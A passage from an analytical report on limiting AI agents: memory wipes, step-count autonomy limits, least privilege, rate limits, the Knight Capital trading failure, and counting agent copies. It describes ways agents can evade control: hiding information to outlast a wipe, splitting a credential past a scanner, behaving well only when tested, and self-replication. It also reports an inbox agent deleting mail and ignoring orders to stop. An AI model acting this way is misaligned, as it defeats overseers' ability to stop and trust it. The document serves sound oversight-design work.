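The figure for shared notes assumes that they pass on all of the drift, but they may pass on less because a summary leaves things out. Menon and colleagues gave their models complete histories, so their results don't show how much drift a page of notes would pass on.

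The objection holds for chains that restart automatically. It is weaker if a person has to read the notes and start each new run, as ank would require, because the chain then includes nine reviews that the single run lacks. Whether those reviews help depends on the reader.

### Wiping the memory

One remedy for chaining is to wipe the agent's memory between runs. The stored model normally doesn't change while the agent works, so the agent's memory of a job is in the conversation, the summaries and any notes it has saved. The harness can delete all of these and start the next run with only the original instructions. People can still keep a full record for review, as long as the agent can't open it.

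Deleting the notes isn't enough if the agent has left traces elsewhere. Half-finished edits show the next run where the last one stopped, and a password that an intruder created one day still works the next. A thorough wipe therefore has to reset the sandbox and undo any changes that nobody has approved. An agent with a reason to outlast its limit could also hide information in ordinary files.

A wipe rules out any job that doesn't fit in a single run. It also discards what the agent has learned. The repair agent might try the same failed fix every night, and it would forget a programmer's warning to leave the payment code alone unless somebody added it to the agent's standing instructions. Some of the lost history may also have been keeping the agent working toward its goal. Arike and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a history produced by Claude 3.5 Sonnet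 than when it continued its own, though most of the individual differences weren't statistically significant.

A compromise is to wipe everything except a short handover note that a person has read and approved. A list of failing tests and rejected fixes would save the repair agent a lot of repetition and would be unlikely to pass on bad habits. Having software screen the notes instead would be riskier, given that OpenAI's model got a credential past a scanner by splitting it in two.

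How much an agent loses in a full wipe depends on its job. The repair agent usually takes on a new fault each night, so it would lose little more than the time it takes to reread the code. OpenAI's long-running model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and probably could not have done so with hourly wipes.

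## How many steps should an agent take before a person approves more?

A step limit caps the number of actions an agent takes, rather than the hours or tokens it uses. Takayuki Osogami's *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), a position paper from IBM Research in Tokyo, proposes basing regulation on such a limit. Each agent would have an autonomy limit, the largest number of consecutive actions it may take before a person must approve more.

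Osogami is concerned with human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe, not smaller harms such as deleted databases. He thinks developers can exclude harmful actions when they build an agent, and that a few harmless actions in a row are probably still harmless. But he argues that nobody can be sure of that for thousands or millions of actions that an agent has chosen to reach a goal. In an earlier version of the paper, he offered the limit as a starting point for discussion and called it neither new nor sufficient. In the May 2025 revision, he instead calls for a ban on sequences that long and sets out what developers would have to file.

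### Why not count computing power?

Regulators already use a different measure, the amount of computing used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Osogami accepts that this works fairly well for ordinary language models, which share a basic design and differ mainly in size and training data. A common rule of thumb puts the total at 6ND, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens it learned from. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion such values and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so its total is about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold. But an agent can also gain ability after training by searching through many possible plans while it works, and the training total doesn't measure that gain.

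Counting the computing an agent uses while it works might seem to fix the problem. Osogami has four objections:

- Researchers know much less about how ability grows with this kind of computing than with training.
- Several people can run the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing of one another, and the more of them there are, the likelier it is that one agent finds a loophole that breaks an important rule.
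- An agent can store the results of one run and use them in another, so it is unclear where a run begins and ends.
- An agent that retrains itself on its own successes may later do in one step what once took a long search, so the computing it uses can fall while its ability rises.

AISI's tests have since weakened the first objection, at least for hacking. The second and third also apply to Osogami's own measure, since an operator can get around a step limit by running more copies or by chaining runs with notes. The fourth applies less to step counts, because an agent that has learned to think faster still has to take a step to send an email. Osogami would keep computing thresholds but not rely on them alone.

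Other researchers have tried to measure how much an agent changes its surroundings, for example by checking whether certain situations that were reachable before it acted are still reachable. Such a measure requires observing the state of the environment, which is easy in a small simulated grid but infeasible for the world economy. Actions are easier to track because the developer defines them in advance and the agent can record each one as it happens.

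Osogami makes this argument with a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which the next state of the world depends only on the current state and the action taken in it. Safety researchers normally ask whether an action is safe in a given state. Since nobody can observe the full state, Osogami instead asks whether the sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, a_{T−1} is safe whatever the starting state. He grants that this may sound overly conservative, but replies that the starting state may matter little in practice. In ergodic processes, its influence fades over time, as the influence of a deck's original order does with repeated shuffling.

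Osogami concedes that the real world is generally not ergodic, and this weakens his argument more than he suggests. An ergodic process can eventually get from any state to any other, so nothing in it is irreversible, but the limit is supposed to prevent irreversible catastrophes. The starting state matters in small cases too. If the repair agent deletes an old backup and then rewrites a database, the outcome depends on whether a second backup exists.

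### Adding one action at a time

Osogami calls a sequence acceptable if its existential risk is low and strongly acceptable if that risk is very low. Under his rule, once there is enough evidence that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable, sequences of T actions are acceptable and agents may take T actions in a row. An agent that hasn't finished after T actions consults a person and may continue under careful supervision. A new sequence can also start after a person has intervened.

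The earlier version of the paper spells out the assumption behind the rule. Suppose each sequence z has an unknown risk score g(z), and z is acceptable if g(z) ≤ 0. Suppose also that the scores of two sequences never differ by more than the distance between them, and that a strongly acceptable sequence has a score of −1 or lower. If distance means the difference in length, adding one action gives

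g(z_T) ≤ g(z_{T−1}) + 1 ≤ −1 + 1 = 0,

so the longer sequence is acceptable. It may not be strongly acceptable, so the limit can't rise again until somebody has gathered evidence about sequences of length T.

Taken literally, this measure of distance makes all sequences of the same length equally risky, since the distance between them is zero. Running the same test twice would be as dangerous as deleting the backup and then the database. The assumption makes more sense if it applies to the riskiest sequence of each length, so that one more action raises the worst possible score by at most 1. But then the evidence has to cover the worst sequence of T − 1 actions, not just typical ones.

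The same reasoning can justify a computing threshold. If all models trained with up to 10²⁴ operations are strongly acceptable, models trained with 10²⁵ are acceptable. That is a tenfold jump, whereas the step rule allows only one more action. Going from 1,000 actions to a million would take 999,000 rounds of evidence under the step rule, but only three with tenfold jumps. Osogami would let governments choose the starting set, the measure of distance and the size of the jump, with advice from scientists. He uses 1,000 actions as an illustration but doesn't recommend a number.

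He doesn't mind that the process is slow, and writes that it is intended to delay the growth of autonomy. People usually catch their mistakes in time because they act slowly and on a small scale, but agents may not give them that chance.

### Which actions count?

Osogami counts operations that affect the environment, such as producing a document, searching the web or using an outside tool. He does not count reasoning.

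A web search changes almost nothing outside the agent, but it is worth counting as a step because what an agent reads can make a later step harmful. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that reading a database is harmless by itself, but reading it and then emailing an outsider may leak its contents. A count that ignored reading would miss the first of those two steps.

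Osogami does not say what a single action may include, and the limit depends on the answer. If the repair agent can "run a command", one action might correct a spelling mistake, end every process on a machine or start a script that takes 10,000 further actions. Even a limit of one action would not make that agent safe, so the rule would have no safe starting point. Developers would have to replace the general command with narrow ones, such as "run this team's tests", or count every action a script takes. Narrow commands are safer, but they remove some of the flexibility that makes agents useful.

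### What a developer would file

In the revised paper, a developer would file the agent's action space (the list of actions it can take), its autonomy limit, and evidence that it is safe up to that limit. For the repair agent, the list might include opening a file, editing it, running the tests and proposing a change. The limit might be 50 actions, and the evidence might be a record of earlier runs of up to 49 actions.

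The three parts depend on one another. If the team later connects the agent to its chat service, the old record will no longer cover everything the agent can do, and the limit would have to drop until there was evidence about sequences that include sending messages. Someone other than the developer would also need to check the step count, and the model's supplier may not be able to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company cannot reliably link separate requests into a single session when customers build their own agents.

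### Ten trillion ways to take ten actions

If an agent can choose among k actions at each step, there are kᵀ possible sequences of length T. With 20 actions and ten steps, that is 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion. A machine that tested a million sequences a second would need about four months to test them all. Two more steps would raise the time to 130 years. The real number of sequences is even higher, because a single action such as "send an email" covers every email anybody could write.

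Therefore, nobody can directly check every sequence of length T − 1. A developer could prove some things about these sequences without running them. For example, if no action on the list can move money, no sequence of those actions will move money directly. But such a proof can't cover how people and other systems respond to the agent. Evidence about whatever can't be proved has to come from a sample of runs.

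### What do 1,000 clean runs show?

Suppose an agent's true chance of causing serious harm in a run is p, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A thousand clean runs show that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean runs, or about 4.7 million runs if one fails. The repair agent runs once a night, so one team would collect this evidence very slowly.

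| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time for one team | Time for 1,000 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.7 years | 1 night |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 82 years | 30 nights |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 8,200 years | 8.2 years |

The last column assumes that all the teams use the same agent for eight years, but developers replace their models much more often. It also assumes that the runs are independent. If a thousand teams have similar code and ask for similar repairs, a regulator learns less from their runs than from the same number of independent runs.

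Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high, because a service that hosts a million runs a day could have a failure every day and still meet that bound. This might be tolerable if a failure meant a lost file, but Osogami is worried about events that must not happen even once. In the earlier version of his paper, he considers comparing two agents by the average difference in their outputs, then notes that an average may be unsuitable for risks that are extremely improbable and extremely severe. The same caution applies to clean runs, because 3/n bounds only the average failure rate over the situations those runs happened to include.

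Sampling also can't establish the limit Osogami wants, which is one that holds however developers build their agents. If every sequence of 49 actions were safe, any agent could safely take 49 actions from the same list, but nobody can verify that every sequence is safe. A sample shows only that the sequences one agent tends to choose are safe. A more capable agent with the same tools may choose quite different ones, including some that the first agent would never have found. Clean runs are still useful evidence about a particular agent doing a particular job, but testers would have to start the record again for each new model.

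### Failures that a clean record can hide

Some harm takes a long time to appear. The repair agent might introduce a weakness that intruders don't discover for six months, and until then the run would seem harmless. Osogami proposes using an agent at its current limit for some period and raising the limit only if nothing bad happens. With a six-month wait, raising the limit from 20 actions to 40, one action at a time, would take ten years. A shorter wait would be more practical but would miss slower harms, and any wait could miss a harm that takes longer to appear.

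Other harm appears only once a sequence reaches a certain length. Taking over The Last Ones, AISI's mock company network, requires 32 steps. If each step took one action, an agent limited to 31 actions could never complete the takeover. A developer could collect millions of runs without a takeover and then, following the rule, raise the limit to 32. The rule formally requires a safety margin, since a strongly acceptable sequence must still be acceptable after one more action. But counting completed takeovers can't establish that margin, because the count doesn't measure how close the agent came to one.

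Testers can do better by counting partial progress towards harm as a failed test. If an agent reaches step 20 of an attack, that is already a good reason to stop raising its step limit. This works for dangers that testers recognise, such as break-ins, but much less well for a catastrophe nobody has imagined.

Developers can also test sequences longer than they intend to allow. After its long-running model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed, OpenAI concluded that tests are most useful when they match the length of real runs. A developer who wants a limit of 50 steps could test runs of 100 in a sandbox. Osogami warns that testing for existential risk in a real environment could cause the harm being tested for, and that a simulated environment might reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

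Osogami mentions that an agent might recognise a test and behave well until it ends, wait until a set date to misbehave, or misbehave only when its supervisors aren't paying attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats changes in behaviour under test as a current problem. It warns that a model able to tell when it is being tested may understate its harmful capabilities. It also holds that agents should earn autonomy by demonstrating reliability, but an agent that can recognise a test could gain autonomy by behaving reliably only during the test.

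More clean test runs don't help here, because they don't show how the agent behaves when nobody is testing it. Records from real work are better evidence, since the agent has less reason to think it is being examined, though it may still be waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. If it does misbehave, the limit allows it only T actions before a person checks. That is valuable protection when T is 20, but much weaker when T is 20,000, and T will have been raised that far because of a record the agent produced while it was behaving well.

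### Counting across several agents

Agents that divide up a job don't act in a single sequence. If one agent takes ten actions and passes its results to two others, which take 20 each, the job has taken 50 actions even though no agent has taken more than 20. Osogami would draw the actions as a graph, in which each action is a point and lines connect it to the actions that used its results. The rule then applies to the size of the graph, so graphs of N actions are acceptable once there is enough evidence that all graphs of N − 1 actions are strongly acceptable. With a limit of 50 actions, the three agents would now have to stop, and an operator couldn't get around the limit by adding more agents.

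Evidence about graphs is even harder to collect than evidence about sequences. With ten actions in a fixed order, each action may or may not use the result of each earlier one, so there are 2⁴⁵ possible patterns, or about 35 trillion, without counting differences in what the actions are.

Somebody also has to know which agents belong to the graph. A central controller can keep the count for the agents it directs, but agents without one would have to report their actions to each other. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank where an advisory agent reads confidential information about a deal and then asks a trading agent for help. The trading agent's reply may leave the advisory agent holding information from both sides of a barrier meant to separate them. Each agent stayed within its own rules, and only somebody who could see both records would notice the breach. A bank can arrange for somebody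 to see both records when the agents are its own.

Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. In a mild example, Claude Opus 4.7 used the method that OpenAI's model had published during the training contest. The two agents' actions arguably formed one graph, but neither operator had meant to connect the agents, and neither could have counted the graph. Counting every such link would hardly help, because if reading a public web page joined an agent to whatever had written it, a large share of the world's agents would soon belong to one graph, and all of them would have to stop.

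### What happens at the stop?

Suppose an agent takes 600 actions a day and needs a person's approval to continue after every 20, which means 30 reviews a day. A company with 100 such agents would need 3,000 reviews a day, or 100 hours of work at two minutes each. Raising the limit to 200 actions would cut the number of reviews to 300, but each would cover ten times as many actions, so the company would save time only if its reviewers examined each action less closely.

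Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks by default for approval of every action, which amounts to an autonomy limit of one. In Anthropic's data, new users turn this off completely in about 20% of sessions, while people who have used the agent for about 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring the work, and argues that a legal duty to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

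Anthropic sells the agent, and its figures don't show that monitoring catches dangerous behaviour. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, or because the agent was slow or doing too much. The argument against approving every action is still persuasive, but it is weaker against a stop every 50 or 100 actions, which is closer to the periodic checking that experienced users seem to prefer.

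Kaptein and colleagues doubt that approval is enough on its own, since a hurried reviewer may simply click yes and the violation may have happened before the request arrived. They propose software outside the agent that, like OpenAI's monitor, follows the whole run. It estimates the chance that the next action would break a rule and calls in a person when that seems worthwhile. Such software could stop an agent that has read a confidential file and is about to email an outsider, even if the email is only its second action. A limit of 20 steps would not stop that email. But the software can catch it only if somebody has thought to write a rule about confidential files. A step limit, like a timer, works even when nobody has foreseen the danger, and the same software can apply one by calling in a person after a set number of actions, whatever they were.

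## What does limiting where and how fast an agent acts achieve?

A step limit comes too late if the agent does something disastrous before the first check. A limit on operating space can prevent that by making the action impossible. A limit on action rate still allows the action but spreads repetitions over a longer period, so that people have time to step in.

### Keeping an agent to its job

When an agent controls a physical machine, distance provides much of the protection for people nearby. A robot arm bolted to a laboratory bench can't hit anybody across the room, whatever its software outputs. An operator can put a warehouse robot behind a fence, which anyone can check, or program a drone to turn back at the edge of a field.

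In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to what an agent can do as well as where it can go. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions open to the agent. They think an AI system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most escapes. A narrow agent is trained for a single kind of work, such as driving a car or operating a drug-discovery robot, and they suggest restricting its affordances to that work. They accept that some risk would remain and that several narrow agents might collude.

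Restricting an agent to one job doesn't prevent it from doing harm within that job. A car that can only drive can still run somebody over, and a drug-discovery robot might make a poison. But the car can't empty a bank account, so its makers can concentrate on testing how it drives.

In software, the equivalent is least privilege, an old rule of computer security that gives each person or program only the access its task requires. Jia An Liu's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom*, written for the United Nations University, recommends it as the starting point for any institution that uses agents. The repair agent needs to read the code, edit a separate branch, run the tests and propose a change. It doesn't need the team's chat, the customer database or the power to publish code. On Anthropic's service, however, a new job starts with all of the customer's connectors by default.

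Removing some of an agent's access also reduces the number of ways it can combine services. An agent with 12 connectors has 66 pairs to combine, and any pair might let it carry private information from one service to another. With three connectors there are only three pairs, few enough for a person to consider each one.

Liu describes how an agent with too much access can cause problems without any bad intention. Asked to find an old email, the agent fails and writes a script, which produces an error. It then installs missing software, which conflicts with something else, and finally decides to reinstall the whole system. Each step looks reasonable after the one before. An agent without permission to install software would have got stuck early and had to ask for help. Liu thinks blocking such actions works better than instructing the model to ask first, because the model may stop following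 the instruction over a long series of actions. In one reported case, a security researcher at Meta set an agent called OpenClaw to work on her inbox, and it began deleting messages and ignored her instructions to stop. An inbox agent has to read messages, but it can do a lot of useful sorting without permission to delete them.

Least privilege helps less when the job itself requires the dangerous action. *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026) describes an agent at Anthropic that cleaned up a computing cluster by deleting jobs nobody needed. One step in its procedure returned nothing, so the filter that depended on it vanished and the resulting command matched every job. It deleted about 200 jobs in 90 seconds, affecting about 20 engineers. Some were long training runs that may not have saved their progress. The agent was using Malhotra's own access key, so it did nothing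 he wasn't permitted to do himself. Without permission to delete, it couldn't have done the cleanup, and a person would have had to start each deletion. But there was no way to limit that permission to a small number of deletions.

### Antarctica and the forgotten server

*On Static Nature of Intelligence*, by ank, proposes banning agents from uninhabited places and enforcing the ban through international cooperation, guarantees built into chips and persistent training. If the ban is meant to keep agents from acting where nobody would notice them, it suits robots, since one digging under the Antarctic ice might misbehave for months before anyone noticed.

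But people can live near an agent without watching what it does. A data centre on the edge of a city can run an agent all night while nobody reads its output, and today's agents do nearly all their work in data centres and over networks. An agent trying to escape notice would gain nothing by going to Antarctica, where there are few computers to run it. The ban would matter more if robots could mine, build and generate power without human help, but it would also stop them from exploring the seabed or other planets, which they are unusually well suited to do.

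The digital counterpart of a remote island is a machine or account that nobody monitors, such as an old server or a test account left open after its test ended. An operator could restrict an agent to machines and accounts where a log records its actions and a named person receives the alerts. This would serve the same purpose as ank's ban and would apply to the agents that exist now.

### Reach through people and other software

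A list of accounts and networks covers only what an agent can touch directly. The repair agent can't reach the computers of customers who run the team's program, but its code can end up there once a reviewer accepts the change and the team publishes the next version. A security weakness in that code may then be on thousands of machines that were never on the agent's list.

Messages extend an agent's reach in the same way. Suppose it can write to ten employees, each of whom has access to 20 systems that the others lack. The agent could then reach any of 200 systems by persuading one employee. Other software can be easier to use this way than people, since a program that accepts a request usually carries it out without checking the reason for it. The agent may also start jobs that start further jobs. Malhotra's team has the cluster label every job with the identity of the agent that began the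 chain, so that limits on the agent also apply to all the jobs in it.

Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" as their preferred alternative to agents. It would only estimate how probable an answer is, which leaves it almost no way to act directly. They point out that a user could still turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal and having other software carry out the answers. Its forecasts might also change events, since a published prediction about an election can affect how people vote.

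No list can close off these routes without making the agent useless, because people want its work to have some effect. But an operator can put a check on each route, such as the person who reviews the repair agent's change or a rule that messages to outsiders wait for approval. The protection then depends on how carefully people check, as it did with step limits.

### How much happens before somebody stops the agent?

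ank measures speed by how much space an agent covers in a given time. For estimating damage, the action rate is more useful. Let r be the action rate and d the response delay, the time from a harmful action to the moment somebody has stopped the agent. The number of further actions it takes in the meantime is

n = r × d.

An agent that takes 60 actions an hour and runs for seven days before anyone stops it takes 60 × 168 = 10,080 actions. To keep the number under 100, the operator can slow the agent to just under 0.6 actions an hour (100/168 ≈ 0.595) or stop it within 100 minutes. Both are difficult, because at 0.6 actions an hour a 50-action repair would take about three and a half days, and if the repair agent made its mistake at 2:00 a.m., someone would have to stop it by 3:40.

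A person could keep up a pace of one action a minute, so ank's rule that agents should be no faster than people wouldn't prevent the 10,080 actions. A person working a 40-hour week at that pace would take 2,400 actions. The agent takes about four times as many because it runs all 168 hours of the week.

Malhotra's cleanup agent was deleting jobs at a rate of 8,000 an hour. After the incident, a neighbouring team capped deletions at a fixed number an hour for each kind of resource in each part of the cluster. Malhotra estimates that such a cap would have stopped the agent after a few tens of jobs. But the allowance refills, so the cap reduces the damage only if somebody uses the extra time to stop the agent. If the allowance were 20 an hour and the fault went unnoticed over a 60-hour weekend, the agent could delete 1,200 jobs, six times as many as it did without a cap.

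The response delay includes the time it takes somebody to notice the problem, work out what is happening, decide to act and carry out the stop. An alarm can help people notice the problem sooner. Malhotra's team counts how many investigations into failed tests another agent opens each hour. One morning the count rose far above normal, which triggered an alert to the engineer on duty. Each investigation looked sensible, but a single infrastructure fault had caused dozens of the failures. Nobody would have seen that by approving the investigations one at a time.

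Some mistakes are easier to notice than others. If an agent wrongly switches a software test back on, the test fails, a dashboard turns red, and a person can switch it off again. If it wrongly switches a test off, the dashboard stays green while a fault reaches customers. Malhotra therefore lets the agent switch tests back on but allows only people to switch them off. The formula supports this division. At one action an hour, an agent can make about one more mistake if somebody catches the first within an hour, but 672 more if the first stays hidden for four weeks. A single rate limit would be too strict for switching tests on or too loose for switching them off.

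### When one action is enough

The formula counts what the agent does after the first harmful action. That first action has already happened, so if h is the worst harm that any one action can do, the harm before a stop can be as high as

(1 + r × d) × h.

Slowing the agent, even to a standstill, can't reduce this below h. If the repair agent can delete the only copy of a database, it can still do so under a limit of one action a year.

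A rate limit can also fail to protect the most valuable items. Suppose five of the 200 jobs in the cluster were irreplaceable, and a cap stopped the agent after it had deleted 30 at random. The agent would have destroyed only 15% of the jobs, but there is about a 56% chance that it would have deleted at least one of the five.

For this reason Malhotra proposes setting limits by how serious a mistake would be. If the agent can undo the change by itself and the damage from a mistake would be tolerable, it may go ahead while the system keeps a record. Otherwise somebody else has to approve, with what he calls a second key. For example, an agent may switch a new feature on for staff and test systems, watch for complaints and switch it off again, but it can't release the feature to customers without approval.

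One could turn this into a single severity-weighted limit. Give each action i a weight wᵢ for the harm it might do, and require that the weights in any hour add up to no more than a budget W:

Σ wᵢ ≤ W.

If an agent has an hourly budget of 100, editing a draft might weigh 1, deleting one of its own temporary jobs 5, and deleting a colleague's running job 200. The agent could make 100 edits or delete 20 of its own jobs in an hour. It could not delete the colleague's job without help, because that action alone exceeds the budget.

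The weights are hard to set. Deleting a file is trivial if there is a backup and may be a disaster if there isn't, and the software that applies the limit may not have that information. Using weights also means treating harms as if they add up, which isn't true of combinations such as reading a secret and then emailing an outsider. And whoever sets the weights will probably draw on accidents that have already happened. Even crude weights would be better than treating a spelling correction and a deleted database as equal, but weights work best where there is an agreed unit of harm, as there is in financial markets.

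### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

For many years, automated trading programs have acted faster than people can follow, and regulators limit them in several ways. The best-documented failure happened at Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. The following account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets.

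Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012, its staff installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched this function on. So when trading opened on 1 August, the eighth server began running the old function.

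The old function originally had its own limit, a counter that stopped it from sending orders once it had bought or sold what the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the function. Seven years later, the server kept sending orders for customers whose requests it had already filled.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, or almost 1,500 trades a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million because it traded so fast and took so long to stop. The average loss was about $115 a trade, so a cap on the size of a single order wouldn't have helped.

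Knight had plenty of chances to shorten the delay. Starting at 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw a huge position building up as soon as trading began, but the screen they were watching didn't show the limits, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight then tried to fix the problem before anyone had diagnosed it. It removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those began to misfire as well. Disconnecting the program from the market would have worked without a diagnosis, but staff had no clear instructions on when to do that.

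Knight had a suitable limit, a $2 million maximum on the account where the unwanted trades piled up. If the $6.65 billion of positions grew at a steady pace, they passed that limit in about one second. But the limit wasn't connected to the program that sent the orders, so the program kept sending them.

### What the trading rules limit

The US market access rule was already in force. The SEC adopted it in November 2010 to systematically limit the financial exposure that market access can create, according to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to reject orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital threshold, orders of an unreasonable price or size, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep direct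 and exclusive control of these financial checks, so a customer who wants to trade faster can't switch them off.

The European Union's rules limit pace more directly. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), trading firms must cap the number of messages they send to an exchange and the value of each order. After a program has applied its strategy a set number of times, the system must shut off until a designated member of staff switches it back on. Firms must also be able to cancel all outstanding orders immediately, and their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds. A companion regulation for exchanges, published on EUR-Lex, requires them to limit how many orders each member sends per second. A third, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566* (2017), sets out how to calculate the ratio of unexecuted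 orders to completed trades, which exchanges limit to prevent disorderly trading.

Some exchanges also have speed bumps, which hold each incoming order for a tiny fraction of a second, mainly to protect slower traders from faster ones. A speed bump doesn't reduce the action rate. If an exchange had held every order for a thousandth of a second, Knight's orders would each have arrived a thousandth of a second later, still at nearly 1,500 a second. A hold protects against mistakes only if it lasts longer than people take to notice them, as holding an agent's emails for an hour might.

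| Limit | What it restrains | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capital threshold | Total financial exposure | Losses below a threshold that is too high |
| Cap on order value | The size of one order | Millions of small orders |
| Orders per second | The pace of a burst | A slow error, or one large order |
| Cap on repetitions | How long a program repeats itself unattended | Harm on the first few repetitions |
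| Speed bump | How soon an order can trade | Any number of orders |

Of these, the cap on repetitions fits Knight's failure best. Each customer order led to almost 19,000 trades on average. A cap of 100 trades per order would have allowed at most 21,200 in total, about half of one per cent of the actual number. A limit on orders per second might not have helped much, since a broker of Knight's size would have needed a generous one. The program could make some 7,400 trades before a five-second alert sounded, so an alert alone would not have been enough and the stop would have had to be automatic.

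These calculations cover one accident and don't measure how well the rules work in general. Regulators publish orders about failures, but a limit that stops a faulty program in its first second rarely leads to a published investigation. The record does show that having a rule isn't enough. Knight's own review had concluded that the firm complied with the market access rule. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges, in the agency's first enforcement action under that rule. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of problems found by the body that oversees US brokers, still lists firms with unreasonable capital thresholds and firms that leave certain types of order out of their checks.

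### How far the comparison goes

Trading controls can apply one threshold to the total value of thousands of different orders, because an exposure of $2 million means much the same whichever shares it involves. The actions of an agent that edits code, answers customers and books travel can't be added up this way. If an agent only makes payments, however, an operator could copy the brokers' controls almost unchanged.

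Trading orders also have to pass through a broker or an exchange in a fixed format, and the law makes particular firms responsible for checking them. A general-purpose agent, by contrast, may act through a web browser, a chat service and a program it has just written, each belonging to a different company. Knight's router also did not try other routes into the market, while Liu's email-searching agent responds to every obstacle by trying something else.

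The EU requires trading firms to monitor their programs in real time while the programs are sending orders. Because markets close, those are mostly hours when people are at work. The repair agent starts at two in the morning because everyone is asleep, so monitoring it in the same way would be harder.

Stopping is hard for both trading programs and AI agents. When Knight stopped sending orders, it still held billions of dollars in unwanted positions, and EU trading firms must be able to shut a program down without disrupting the market. But trading mistakes are often easier to reverse. A trader can usually sell what it bought by mistake, though it may lose money, and exchanges can cancel trades after certain malfunctions of their own systems, whereas no one can undo the disclosure once an agent has emailed confidential information to a stranger.

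One of the controls Knight lacked was a comparison of the orders leaving its router with those that had gone in, and the SEC criticised the firm for this. Such a comparison needs no common unit of harm. A harness could compare the repair agent's edits with the fault reports that led to them, and halt the agent if a single report had led to 500 edits.

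## Why limit how many copies of an agent run?

A harness that compares the repair agent's edits with its fault reports can stop a single misbehaving agent. But an operator can run a thousand agents, each well within its limits on how long, where and how fast it may run, and together they can do far more than those limits were meant to allow. A cap on the number of copies addresses this directly, though someone must first decide what to count.

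### What counts as one copy?

An operator may start several copies deliberately, for example when a company sets the repair agent to work on 50 projects at once. An agent may also start helpers, perhaps one to read the code and another to run the tests. A model might even install a copy of itself on a new machine, where it no longer depends on whoever ran the original.

The provider of a hosted service loads the model onto its servers in advance, and each server handles many sessions at once. Suppose 100 servers each handle 200 sessions. One could count one model, 100 loaded servers or 20,000 sessions. If 15,000 of those sessions are waiting for a person to reply, one could also count 5,000 active agents. A cap of 10,000 would permit this deployment on every count except sessions.

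Sessions are probably the best unit for counting copies, because each has its own assignment and its own record of what it has done. A count of sessions can still understate the amount of work being done, because one session can handle ten jobs at once, and a session that runs ten times as fast can do the work of ten.

Published figures for the size of agent fleets are hard to compare because they use different units. *Agents of Chaos* reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gained 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks. Those are accounts, so an agent that ran once counts as much as one that runs all day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a set of tests in July 2026. That is the number of runs started, and fewer may have been running at any one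 moment.

Helpers raise a different problem. If each agent may start at most five helpers, and the helpers may do the same, three rounds produce

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents.

Some harnesses cap helpers by default, but a cap on each agent's helpers limits the size of the whole family only if the number of rounds is also limited. Without a limit on rounds, the operator has to count all the agents in the family together, much as Osogami would count actions across a whole graph. Malhotra's practice of labelling every job with the agent that began the chain would make that possible.

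Researchers who study self-replication use a stricter definition. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai (2025) require a running copy that has the same functions as the original and survives if the original stops. They therefore mostly left out models that people can reach only over the internet. If OpenAI switched off the server behind one of its models, an agent using that model and any "copy" it had made would both stop. The provider of a hosted model can count its copies and switch them all off, but nobody has that central control over a copy that has installed itself elsewhere.

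Copies need not be exact, either. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested models that reproduced by copying their own weights (the adjustable values that make up a model) with small random changes, and others that taught a new model from their own output. Small models could reproduce and evolve in these ways, but replication by teaching is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model. A rule that counted only identical files would miss a copy with even one altered value.

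### Slower growth or a lower ceiling?

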